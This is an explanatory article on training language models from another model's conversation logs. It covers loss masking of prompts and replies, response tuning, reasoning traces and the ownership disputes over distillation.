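# Can a Model Learn from One Side of a Conversation? Training on Model Outputs and the Ownership of Generated Text

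## What a conversation log contains and how a model is trained on it

A large language model is a program that continues text, and developers make one by training it on existing text. People wrote most of that text, but a growing share comes from other language models. A developer collects one model's replies and trains a second model on them, which is usually called distillation. The practice is cheap and common, but it is disputed because companies that sell access to the strongest models forbid customers to use the replies to build competing models.

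Suppose someone has a log of 10,000 conversations with a commercial model and is deciding whether to train another model on it. Each conversation consists of a 60-token prompt typed by a user and a 300-token reply from the model. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which language models process text.) Users wrote 600,000 of the tokens, and the commercial model generated the other 3 million, or five-sixths of the log. The prompts and replies need to be considered separately because they have different authors, a model learns different things from each, and they may be subject to different terms in the provider's contract.

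### Tokens, loss and fine-tuning

At every position in a text, a language model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The vocabulary is a fixed list with tens of thousands of entries or more. To generate text, the program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats. Training uses the same probabilities. The developer feeds in existing text, looks up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to raise that probability.

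The number that training reduces is the loss:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens that count toward the loss, xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave xₜ based on everything before it. Suppose a reply in the log reads "The capital is Canberra", with each word as one token. If the model in training gives the four words probabilities of 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, their negative logarithms are 0.92, 0.69, 0.22 and 1.61, and the loss is the average, 0.86. "Canberra" contributes the most, nearly half of the total, so training changes the model most at that word. A perfect prediction would have a loss of zero.

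In this formula, the correct token is whichever one appears in the text, whether or not the text is true. If the reply had given the capital as Sydney, training would have raised the probability of "Sydney" in the same way.

Developers apply this procedure at two very different scales. They first train a base model, which continues text of any kind, on an enormous collection of text. They then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. A base model may well continue a question with more questions, but after fine-tuning on conversations it tends to answer. Fine-tuning takes far less computation. *Vicuna* (2023), from a group of university researchers called LMSYS, describes fine-tuning LLaMA, a base model from Meta, on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared. Training the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA had taken 135,000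 GPU-hours. The fine-tuning took eight GPUs one day, or 192 GPU-hours, and cost about $300. The team used a loss mask to compute the loss only on the chatbot's side of each conversation, so the users' messages served as context.

When the training examples come from another model, that model is called the teacher and the model being trained is called the student. In the running example, the teacher is the commercial service and the student is whatever base model the holder can get.

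The example log, at 3.6 million tokens, is smaller than several well-known sets of model-generated text whose approximate sizes Lambert gives in *Lecture 7*, part of a course on training methods. Stanford's Alpaca set, from 2023, had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, nearly three times as many as the example log. Tülu 3, from 2024, had about a million prompts and 500 million tokens. OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 collection for training models to reason, had only slightly more prompts than Tülu 3 but about 10 billion tokens. That is more than 8,000 tokens per prompt, compared with roughly 200 in Alpaca. At 360 tokens per conversation, the example log is much closer to Alpaca than to OpenThoughts 3, because commercial services now keep some material out of their logs.

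### What a log holds

Real logs are messier than the example. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations from pages that users of five services had chosen to make public, and compared them with earlier collections. The earlier collections include ShareGPT, taken from a website where people posted their ChatGPT conversations, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations recorded through a public demonstration site.

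| Log | Conversations | Average turns | Tokens per user message | Tokens per reply | Replies as share of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 10,000 | 1 | 60 | 300 | 83% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 70 | 216 | 76% |
| ShareGPT | 94,145 | 3.5 | 94 | 348 | 79% |
| ShareChat | 142,808 | 4.6 | 135 | 1,115 | 89% |

So the example has realistic proportions, though it is a little short by recent standards. User messages in ShareChat vary widely in length, with a mean of 135 tokens and a standard deviation of 1,821, presumably because some people paste in whole documents. The author of a pasted document may never have used the service.

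On the prompt side, the first message usually makes sense alone, but follow-ups such as "Shorter, please" or "that function still crashes" often mean little without the reply that prompted them. Such follow-ups do contain the person's judgment of what the model wrote, which a first prompt cannot. The number of follow-ups in a log depends on the service. Yan and colleagues counted 5.3 turns per conversation on ChatGPT and 1.4 on Perplexity, which people use largely as a search engine. The example log has one exchange per conversation, so it contains no follow-ups.

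A log may also contain reasoning traces. Many current models write out their reasoning before they reply, trying approaches and checking intermediate results, and the reply can be a small part of what the model generated. Commercial services normally withhold this reasoning. OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning tokens but offers a summary on request, according to its developer guide, *Reasoning models*. Anthropic has a similar rule, set out in *Thinking*. No setting returns the raw trace, a different model writes the summary, and customers using the newest models get an empty field unless they ask for the summary. Both companies still charge for the hidden tokens.

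The missing part can be large. In a sample usage record from OpenAI, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning, which left 162 for the customer to read. This is one illustrative request, not an average, but at that ratio each 300-token reply in the example log would have had about 1,900 hidden tokens behind it. The whole log would lack about 19 million tokens, five times as many as it contains.

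Some logs do include the model's full reasoning trace. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published for download, can record everything it generates. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how software should return the full traces of the company's own open-weight models. Shared pages sometimes include reasoning too. Yan and colleagues could capture it from Grok and Claude but not from ChatGPT, Gemini or Perplexity. The holder of a log would have to check, for each service, whether this text is the full trace or a summary.

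Florian Tramèr, a machine-learning security researcher at ETH Zurich, explains why the gap matters with an analogy in eWeek's *AI Model Distillation Explained*. Learning mathematics from a book that prints only the final answers is much harder than learning from one that works through every step. Lambert judges in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that data from current reasoning models would be very hard to train on without the reasoning tokens. The gap matters most for problems with long derivations and less for requests such as rewording an email, which involve little reasoning.

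### Two senses of distillation

"Distillation" has a strict sense and a common one, and anyone who confuses the two will misjudge what the holder of a log can do.

The strict sense comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. Working at Google on models that classify images and speech, they wanted to replace a large, slow model with a small, fast one. Their starting point was that a good classifier's wrong answers carry information. A model that recognises a photograph of a BMW gives a very small probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot", and the ratio between the two reflects how the model generalises. An ordinary label, which names the right answer and nothing else, throws this away. So they trained the small model to match the large model's entire set of probabilities. Since much of the information sits in ratios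 between tiny numbers (one in a million against one in a billion, say), they first flattened the probabilities with a setting called temperature:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

In this formula, zᵢ is the model's raw score for answer i and T is the temperature. At T = 1, the formula gives the model's ordinary probabilities. A higher T brings them closer together, so unlikely answers count more in training.

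On a standard test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the usual way, made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the small network's training examples. After they corrected one number, the network's built-in bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. Its only information about 3s had come from the large network's estimates of how much each of the other training digits resembled a 3.

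For a language model, strict distillation repeats this at each token. The loss at one position becomes −Σₖ q(k) log p(k), where q(k) is the teacher's probability for token k, p(k) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This requires access to the teacher's probabilities. Lambert points out that the teacher and student must also divide text into the same tokens, which is partly why the method works well within a single company's family of models.

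In its common sense, distillation means training a student on text that a teacher generated. The log records only the tokens the teacher produced, not their probabilities, so at each position q is 1 for the token produced and 0 for every other. The sum then reduces to −log p for that token, and its average over the reply is the ordinary fine-tuning loss given earlier. Anyone who can fine-tune a model on a novel or a set of emails can therefore distil in this sense.

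A student trained on logged text loses the probabilities behind the teacher's replies. If a user asked for a name for a cat, the teacher may have put a probability of 0.4 on "Milo" and 0.3 on "Luna", with the rest spread over other names, but the log records only "Milo". A student that matches probabilities gets the whole list from one conversation, while a student that trains on text would need many replies to the same question. The difference shrinks as the number of replies grows. Lambert shows that minimising the loss on text drawn from the teacher also minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the student's probabilities lie from the teacher's. This assumes that the service draws its replies from the teacher's unaltered probabilities. Sampled text is therefore a noisy version of the same information, and the noise is about as high as it can be when a log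 has only one reply per prompt.

The public dispute is about distillation in the common sense, which Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) defines as training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic calls the method widely used and legitimate, but accuses three Chinese laboratories of distilling its models without permission. Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, issued a joint advisory in September 2026 that seems to use the same definition, judging by the summary in WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a security bulletin for water utilities. After the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce issued a statement rejecting the American accusations and saying that distillation is widespread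 in both countries. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published a translation as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, who leads CSET and once sat on OpenAI's board, explained that distillation now often just means prompting one model to produce training data for another, which differs somewhat from the 2015 method. She added that companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, as Google does for its Gemini Flash series. A company that owns the teacher model can use either method. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, notes that authorised distillers may have the teacher's internal probabilities, while unauthorised ones often have only its outputs.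 The holder of the example log has only the outputs, with or without permission.

### From compression to a question of rights

The practice began as engineering, and for years there was little reason to ask who owned the teacher's answers. Hinton and colleagues credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with earlier work compressing a group of models into one, and their own experiments at Google used models they had trained themselves. In 2023, researchers began using a teacher that belonged to somebody else. ShareGPT made a supply of ChatGPT's replies available to anyone, and within weeks researchers had used them to build Vicuna and a similar model, Koala. LMSYS released Vicuna's training code but not the conversations, and made its online demonstration subject to OpenAI's terms of use and ShareGPT's privacy practices. Around the same time, the news site The Information reported that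 engineers at Google were worried that the company had trained its Bard chatbot partly on ChatGPT replies from ShareGPT, which Google denied. OpenAI's terms forbade customers to use its output to develop competing models. In *When One Machine Learning Model Learns From Another*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2023) asked whether those terms bound a company that had never agreed to them and had only copied text that somebody else had posted, and whether antitrust and fair-use law would let OpenAI enforce such a term at all.

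These difficulties leave the holder of the 10,000 conversations with three questions: whether a student model can learn from the text, who owns it, and whether the holder may train on it. The technical question comes first because the legal ones matter only if the text can teach a student something. Ownership and permission need separate answers because a person can own a text outright and still have promised not to train a model on it.

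## Choosing which side the model is trained to predict

The loss mask affects what a student model learns from a log by marking each token as either a target that counts toward the loss or context used only as input.

Suppose one conversation in the log consists of the prompt "Capital of Australia?" and the reply "Canberra.", with each word and punctuation mark as one token. The student gives the four prompt tokens probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, and the two reply tokens 0.2 and 0.8. Their negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.69, 1.39 and 0.69 for the prompt, and 1.61 and 0.22 for the reply. One formula covers the common settings, with a weight for each side:

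loss = −(a × Σ log p over prompt tokens + b × Σ log p over reply tokens) / (a × Nₚ + b × Nᵣ)

Here a and b are the weights, and Nₚ and Nᵣ are the numbers of prompt and reply tokens.

| Setting | a | b | Loss in the example | Predictions that training improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies only | 0 | 1 | 0.92 | The answer, given the question |
| Both sides | 1 | 1 | 1.15 | The answer and the wording of the question |
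| Weighted sides | 0.5 | 1 | 1.09 | Both, with less emphasis on the question |
| Prompts only | 1 | 0 | 1.27 | The wording of the question |

A developer can't rank the settings by these losses. The reply-only loss is lowest because this student predicts the answer more accurately than the question. To compare two trained models, a developer has to compute the same loss for both, normally on replies that neither was trained on.

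Another option is to delete the prompts and train on the replies alone. The student then has to predict "Canberra" without having read the question. If the probability it gives "Canberra" fell from 0.2 to 0.001 as a result, that token's contribution to the loss would rise from 1.61 to 6.91. Training would make the student more likely to produce text that looks like a reply, but would give it no information about which question the reply answers.

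### Why most developers train on replies only

Most developers still train on replies only, as Vicuna's did. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), which fine-tunes Alibaba's Qwen3 models, masks the prompts by giving each of their tokens the label −100, which the training software ignores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard reasons for masking: the model's job is to answer, and loss on the prompts wastes training on a different task and can lead the model to memorise them. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that masking reduces near-verbatim leakage of training prompts but does not eliminate it.

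Reply-only training also changes how well a model predicts prompts, because the model uses the same parameters to predict prompts and replies. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, found that this training made prompts less probable than under the base model. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) warns that models tuned this way may be unable to write user prompts. A chatbot never has to write them, but Chatterjee and colleagues suspect that a model that predicts instructions badly also understands them less well. If so, including some loss on the prompts during training should help.

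### Adding loss on the prompts

In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested full loss on both sides, which they call instruction modelling. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on seven datasets and compared the results on 21 benchmarks with those of reply-only training. Eighteen of the benchmarks were standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, translation and similar skills, and the other three used a language model to judge open-ended replies.

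The largest gain came on AlpacaEval 1.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's replies to those of an older OpenAI model. On a dataset of 13,533 examples with long prompts and short replies, the win rate was 4.42% with reply-only training and 9.78% with loss on both sides. The rate more than doubled, but from a very low starting point. On another dataset of the same size, it rose from 36.20% to 44.15%.

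Shi and colleagues found that the method helps more when prompts are long relative to replies and when there are few training examples. They tested the effect of the number of examples by drawing smaller and smaller samples from one large collection, keeping the prompts about ten times as long as the replies. The gain grew as the samples shrank, but this result may not apply to small datasets with a different ratio of prompt to reply length. On LIMA, which has only 1,030 carefully chosen examples, the win rate went from 33.06% to 32.94%.

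Their explanation is that a model trained on a few short replies overfits, learning those replies too closely. The model trained on both sides had a higher loss than the reply-only model on LIMA's own replies (1.45 against 1.37), but a lower loss on replies from a different dataset (1.17 against 1.32). The standard test results also fit this explanation. Llama-2-7B averaged 49.32 before any fine-tuning, 45.54 after reply-only training on 9,229 examples, and 48.00 after training on both sides, so including the prompts in the loss prevented about two-thirds of the drop.

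In *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024) had already found a similar dependence on length. They tried ten prompt weights between 0 and 1, with the reply weight fixed at 1. The prompt weight had no significant effect when replies were several times as long as prompts, but it did when replies were about a twelfth as long. In that case, their fitted curve put the best weight at about 0.24. OpenAI's fine-tuning service had a prompt-weight setting, with a default of 0.01, until the company removed it in January 2024.

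The figure of 0.24 is not a general recommendation. Huerta-Enochian and Ko rescaled every benchmark to the same range before fitting the curve, so a benchmark where the weight changed scores by two points counted as much as one where it changed them by twenty. The twenty-point gains came on tests of long replies, where a weight near 1 was best. They had made the short-reply dataset by reversing an ordinary one, so the student read a long answer and had to predict the request behind it. The "prompts" in this dataset were therefore well-written answers, which probably explains why training the student to predict them improved long replies so much.

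Chatterjee and colleagues vary the weights on both the prompt and the reply, which they call weighted instruction tuning. They trained 525 models, using five base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, three datasets, and every combination of weights in steps of 0.2 except zero for both. With the best weights for each of the 15 pairs of model and dataset, the average score over five benchmarks rose by 6.55% relative to reply-only training. Reply-only training was never the best setting, and full weight on both sides was best for only one pair. They recommend a prompt weight between 0 and 0.5 and a reply weight between 0.5 and 1.

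The average gain is probably an overestimate. For each pair, Chatterjee and colleagues picked the best of 35 settings on the same benchmarks they used to report the gain, and picking the best this way produces some improvement even if the weights make no difference. The gain was under 3% in more than half of the pairs. The largest gain, 20.25% for Mistral-7B, came from a prompt weight of 0.6 and a reply weight of 0.4, both outside the recommended ranges.

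In at least one Mistral-7B case, the best prompt weight was zero. Chatterjee and colleagues divide by the unweighted number of target tokens, unlike the formula above. The loss that performed best in that case was therefore the ordinary reply-only loss multiplied by a constant, so training on the prompts cannot have caused the gain.

Six of the pairs gained more than 10%, which is harder to attribute to chance. Later in the same experiment, every model received further training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The models with the weights chosen earlier kept an average advantage of 2.44%, which is a more cautious estimate of the gain.

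Chatterjee and colleagues also found that the best prompt weight tended to be higher when replies were long relative to prompts, the opposite of what the two earlier studies found. But they calculated this correlation from three datasets, too few to outweigh the earlier results.

### Training on replies without their prompts

Although prompts can be worth predicting, a student can do surprisingly well without reading them. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two base models on LIMA's replies with the prompts deleted, a method they call response tuning. In a Stanford NLP Group blog post of the same title, Hewitt recalls that he expected a nonsense model and ran the experiment only to make sure that it failed.

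The resulting models answered ordinary requests. A judge compared their replies with those of the same base model fine-tuned on LIMA in the usual way, so a 50% win rate would mean equal quality. The response-tuned models won about 43% of the time, while the untuned base models won less than 5%. Hewitt and colleagues estimated that slightly under 10% of LIMA replies begin by restating the request, which could have given the model the missing prompt. When they removed most of the restatements and repeated the test on one of the models, the win rate barely changed.

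A second test suggests why this works. Hewitt and colleagues paired up requests and checked whether a model, given one of them, assigned a higher probability to the real reply to that request than to the reply to the other. Guessing would succeed half the time. The base version of Llama-2-7B succeeded 80.4% of the time, and the fine-tuned version 77.4%. The base model could already match requests with answers, but it gave other kinds of text, such as further requests, a higher probability than any answer.

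Suppose that after a request for a tiramisu recipe, a base model puts 90% of its probability on further requests, 8% on a tiramisu recipe and 2% on a cake recipe. Training on replies might make all recipes 50 times as likely relative to further requests. The tiramisu recipe would then have 68% of the probability, the cake recipe 17% and further requests 15%. The trained model would usually give the right recipe, though no training example had paired a request with an answer.

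On this reading, fine-tuning has to show the student what good replies look like, and the base model provides the ability to match a reply to a request. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on one task at a time, so the training replies were the wrong kind for most requests. These datasets included prompts as well as replies. The table shows win rates against ordinary fine-tuning on LIMA.

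| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA replies without prompts | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School maths problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Python code | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained on poems could still explain, in prose, how US states got their names. So fine-tuning does not need to show the model good replies to general requests, although the win rates suggest that such replies improve quality considerably. The poems contained no general questions and answers, so the ability to match them must have come from the base model. The exception was models trained on chess games, which answered almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suggest this may be because nearly all games open with one of a few moves. A base model's ability to match requests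 with answers therefore does not help if fine-tuning makes one way of starting a response overwhelmingly likely.

The strongest evidence for the link involved no training. Hewitt and colleagues multiplied Llama-2-7B's probabilities by those of a hand-written program with three rules. The rules made the reply steadily more likely to end as it grew longer, discouraged repeated words, and changed the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts. None of the rules used the content of the request, yet the combined model won 24.4% of comparisons.

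An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, obtained similar results with Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Mistral models, and measured how leaving out the prompts affected performance. On requests with several separate requirements, Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of them after ordinary fine-tuning and 69% after response tuning. When asked for exam questions, each followed by bracketed keywords separated by semicolons, the response-tuned model put the keywords before the questions and used commas. It also scored lower on school maths problems, at 43.6% compared with 51.0%, though the gap for Gemma-2-9B was little more than one point. Training on prompts paired with replies seems to teach a student model to follow a request exactly.

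Newer base models may follow instructions simply because they saw instruction data before fine-tuning. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that this is true of a growing number of mainstream models, and *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) notes that the Qwen-2.5 base models can already follow instructions. Response tuning should work at least as well on such models, but its success would be weaker evidence of what a model learns from ordinary text. For this reason, Hewitt and colleagues included OLMo, whose developers had not deliberately added instruction data.

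### Tool output in agent logs

No one appears to have repeated these experiments directly on 2026 models. The closest recent work is on agents, which are models that carry out a task by issuing commands and reading the results. Their logs contain text that neither the user nor the model wrote, such as error messages and web pages, and developers normally mask it during training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that a model trained to predict tool output will invent results when it should call the tool.

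Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3 models on 50,000 logs of command-line work, in which tool output made up about 45% of the tokens. They varied only whether tool output was masked, and always masked the user's prompt. After fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter models scored almost the same on 89 command-line tasks, 4.5% with tool output masked and 4.4% when trained to predict it. But after reinforcement learning, in which the models attempted tasks and a program rewarded the successes, the scores were 5.6% with masking and 7.2% without.

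For the 8-billion-parameter models, masking tool output was better with one attempt per task (12.3% against 11.0%), but including it in the loss was better with sixteen (27.0% against 23.6%). Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of commands that the model still tries after reinforcement learning.

In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA found that loss on tool output during an earlier stage of training hurt results after fine-tuning, so they masked it. Zhang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, but the two findings are compatible because Zhang and colleagues also saw no benefit immediately after fine-tuning. Their 8-billion-parameter model was slightly worse at that point, at 7.9% against 9.2%, and any advantage came later. Neither study supports adding loss on what users typed.

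### A rule for choosing

By default, developers should compute the loss on the replies and keep the prompts as context. If the prompts are longer than the replies, a second model with a prompt weight of 0.1 to 0.5 is worth training, especially when the dataset has a few thousand examples or fewer. The developer should choose between the two models on one set of unseen requests and measure the gain on another, to avoid the selection problem in the weighted-loss study. Training without prompts makes sense only when they are missing or unusable, and the student will then probably miss more of the details in a request. In agent logs, tool output should stay masked unless reinforcement learning will follow, in which case the developer should try training both with and without the mask.

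The example log has 10,000 conversations, and its replies are five times as long as its prompts, so the holder would gain little from computing loss on the prompts. Reply-only training is the sensible setting, and what the student learns will depend mainly on the quality of the commercial model's answers.

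## Training on the replies of another model

To train a student model on another model's replies, a developer chooses prompts, collects the teacher's replies, filters them, fine-tunes the student, and tests it on tasks outside the collected set. The holder of the example log starts at filtering, because users have already chosen the prompts and the commercial model has already answered them.

Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) carried out the whole procedure with public data in *Compress-Distill*. They took about 311,000 questions in mathematics, science, common sense and medicine, each with a known answer. An open-weight teacher, Qwen3.5-397B, wrote a reasoning trace and an answer for each question. A program called a verifier checked each answer against the known one, and the teacher tried again when it had failed. This produced 283,335 correct traces, one for about 91% of the questions.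 They then trained several student models, computing the loss only on the replies. They tested the students on unseen questions from the same collections and on benchmarks that had supplied no training questions, such as exams in the humanities.

Their verifier checked only the final answer, so some bad reasoning will have got through. On a question with four options, a teacher that guesses has a 25% chance of passing on its first attempt and a 68% chance of passing at least once in four attempts. The example log is harder to filter because some requests, such as rewording an email, have no answer key. Whoever holds the log could run any code in the replies and recompute the sums, but would have to judge most of the rest by reading a sample.

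The test also needs a fair comparison. The trained student can be compared with the student before training, or with the same model trained on its own replies, because practice at a type of task can raise a score without any help from a stronger model. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026), a paper from the AI company CTGT, reports that training on a Chinese model's replies improved a student's financial reasoning, but that a model trained on its own replies reached the same score. The gain in that case was therefore not evidence that the student had learned anything only the teacher could supply.

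### What one sampled token reveals

The earlier example of a cat's name can show how much a student loses by learning from a log instead of the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens, all names, and the student starts with a probability of 0.25 on each. With either kind of training, one step changes each token's raw score in proportion to the target probability minus the student's. The target is the teacher's probability if the developer trains the student to match probabilities, but if the developer trains it on a log that contains "Milo", the target is 1 for "Milo" and 0 for the other names.

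| Name | Teacher's probability | Change when matching probabilities | Change when the log contains "Milo" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milo | 0.4 | +0.15 | +0.75 |
| Luna | 0.3 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Oscar | 0.2 | −0.05 | −0.25 |
| Nala | 0.1 | −0.15 | −0.25 |

Training on the log pushes "Luna" down as much as "Nala", although the teacher gave "Luna" three times the probability. These errors cancel over many replies to the same question. "Luna" would appear in 30% of them, so its average change would be 0.3 × 0.75 − 0.7 × 0.25, or +0.05, the same as in the third column. But this takes many replies. Estimating the teacher's 0.3 with a standard error of 0.03 takes about 230. A single reply gives only one of four names, while there are 176,851 ways to assign whole-number percentages to the four names so that they add up to 100.

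The errors cancel only if the provider samples from the teacher's true probabilities. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) showed that a provider can alter the sampling so that a student learns much less from the teacher's reasoning traces, while the teacher stays useful to customers.

### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

The first popular student models were trained on ordinary chatbot replies and seemed to learn a great deal from them. Alpaca and Vicuna both started from Meta's LLaMA, and Vicuna's developers claimed that it reached 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Some people in the industry concluded that companies with closed models would soon have no advantage.

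In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on ChatGPT conversations that were already public, computing the loss only on the replies. Most of the data came from about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, with smaller amounts from a research collection and Discord chat servers. The training sets ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. About 70 crowd workers compared the fine-tuned models' replies with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written which. The workers rated about 70% of the best fine-tuned model's replies as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

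The students did much worse on tests with right answers. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions about Wikipedia topics, ChatGPT scored 31, and training on its conversations lowered the scores of both LLaMA models.

| Training data | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

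Training on the broad conversations did not improve scores on tests of coding or general exam knowledge either. Adding more of these conversations did not help, but using a larger base model did.

The students had learned to imitate ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base LLaMA model also did so 13% of the time, and the student trained on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time. A second reply from ChatGPT matched the first 83% of the time. GPT-4 judged that 57% of the base model's replies had an authoritative tone, compared with 98% of the student's. In one example, the student explained the difference between two machine-learning algorithms with an overview, a list and a closing summary, but the explanation was completely wrong. A crowd worker without expertise or much time could easily miss that. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends as the crowd workers' ratings.

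Part of the drop on Natural Questions may come from the scoring. The benchmark counts exact matches, and a student trained on conversations may give the correct answer inside a longer paragraph. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a mismatch between conversational training and short-answer tests. Format may also have helped the students in the last row, which trained on 6,000 short questions and answers like those in the test. So the table probably overstates both the harm from broad data and the knowledge gained from targeted data. Still, no result suggests that the conversations gave a student general knowledge that its base model lacked.

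Their explanation is that a model gets most of its knowledge from its first, enormous round of training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use that knowledge. At 3 million reply tokens, the example log is near the bottom of the range they tested. If it contains the usual mixture of requests, its holder should expect a student that sounds like the commercial model. That can be useful, and the students in this study also became less toxic because they copied the way ChatGPT declines some requests.

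### DeepSeek's students and reasoning traces

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported much better results with a different kind of text, the long reasoning traces that its model R1 wrote before answering. DeepSeek had developed R1's ability to reason this way through reinforcement learning. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), the score of an early version, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students.

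DeepSeek then used about 800,000 samples to fine-tune open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project as a case study, counts about 600,000 samples on reasoning and 200,000 on writing, role-play and other general tasks. All the models received ordinary fine-tuning on text. The two largest, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's o1-mini on coding and mathematics.

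According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the students also beat small models that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning. A small model that rarely solves hard problems earns few rewards to learn from, whereas a teacher's trace gives it a complete solution. Later results conflict, however, on whether distillation or reinforcement learning adds more to a model's reasoning, according to *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary*.

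Other groups looked for the best way to assemble such data. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, built the OpenThoughts 3 collection described earlier, which has about 67 times as much text as the largest set in the ChatGPT imitation study. *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought* (2025) compared teachers and found that students learned more efficiently from R1's traces than from those of QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Qwen students gained more from QwQ's traces than Llama students did, perhaps because QwQ belongs to the same family and Qwen models already assign high probability to text like QwQ's.

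The traces are not the only possible explanation for the progress since 2023. Over the same period, the base models improved, the datasets became far larger, and developers concentrated on mathematics and code, where a verifier can remove wrong answers. To isolate the value of a trace, an experiment has to hold everything else fixed.

### Final answers, summaries and full traces

Griot and colleagues did this by training the same students on the same questions and changing only the text before the answer. In one version, they deleted the trace. In two others, a second model rewrote it at about 9% or 14% of its original length. The table shows overall accuracy on the test questions for students trained with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged.

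| Training text | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 39.0% | 59.0% | 78.1% |
| Trace rewritten at 9% of its length | 50.0% | 62.1% | 81.5% |
| Trace rewritten at 14% of its length | 50.6% | 62.0% | 83.0% |
| Full trace | 52.8% | 65.7% | 86.2% |

Training on full traces also worked better than training on answers alone with a second teacher, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and when Griot and colleagues trained all of a student's parameters. When all parameters were trained, answer-only training was unstable. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 55.0% with answers alone and 86.6% with full traces, and the smallest one scored 0.1% with answers alone. On nearly every question, both answer-only students kept writing until they hit the length limit.

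This problem was not visible in the training loss. For the 9-billion-parameter student, the loss was lower on answers alone (0.289) than on full traces (0.314). Some short answers are easy to predict, and a model can predict them well without learning a method that works on new questions.

Training on shorter, rewritten traces kept most of the benefit. When the Qwen teacher's traces were rewritten at 14% of their length, the largest student in the table retained 96% of the accuracy it had with full traces, and its replies were several times shorter. Cutting off the original traces at the length of the shorter rewrite was clearly worse for the Llama student and, with LoRA, for the smallest Qwen student, so the content of the shortened text matters as well as its length.

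The example log probably lacks less than these results suggest, because nearly every "answer" in this experiment was a letter or a number. A commercial model's 300-token reply to a mathematics question usually includes some working, so it falls somewhere between the first row and the rewritten traces.

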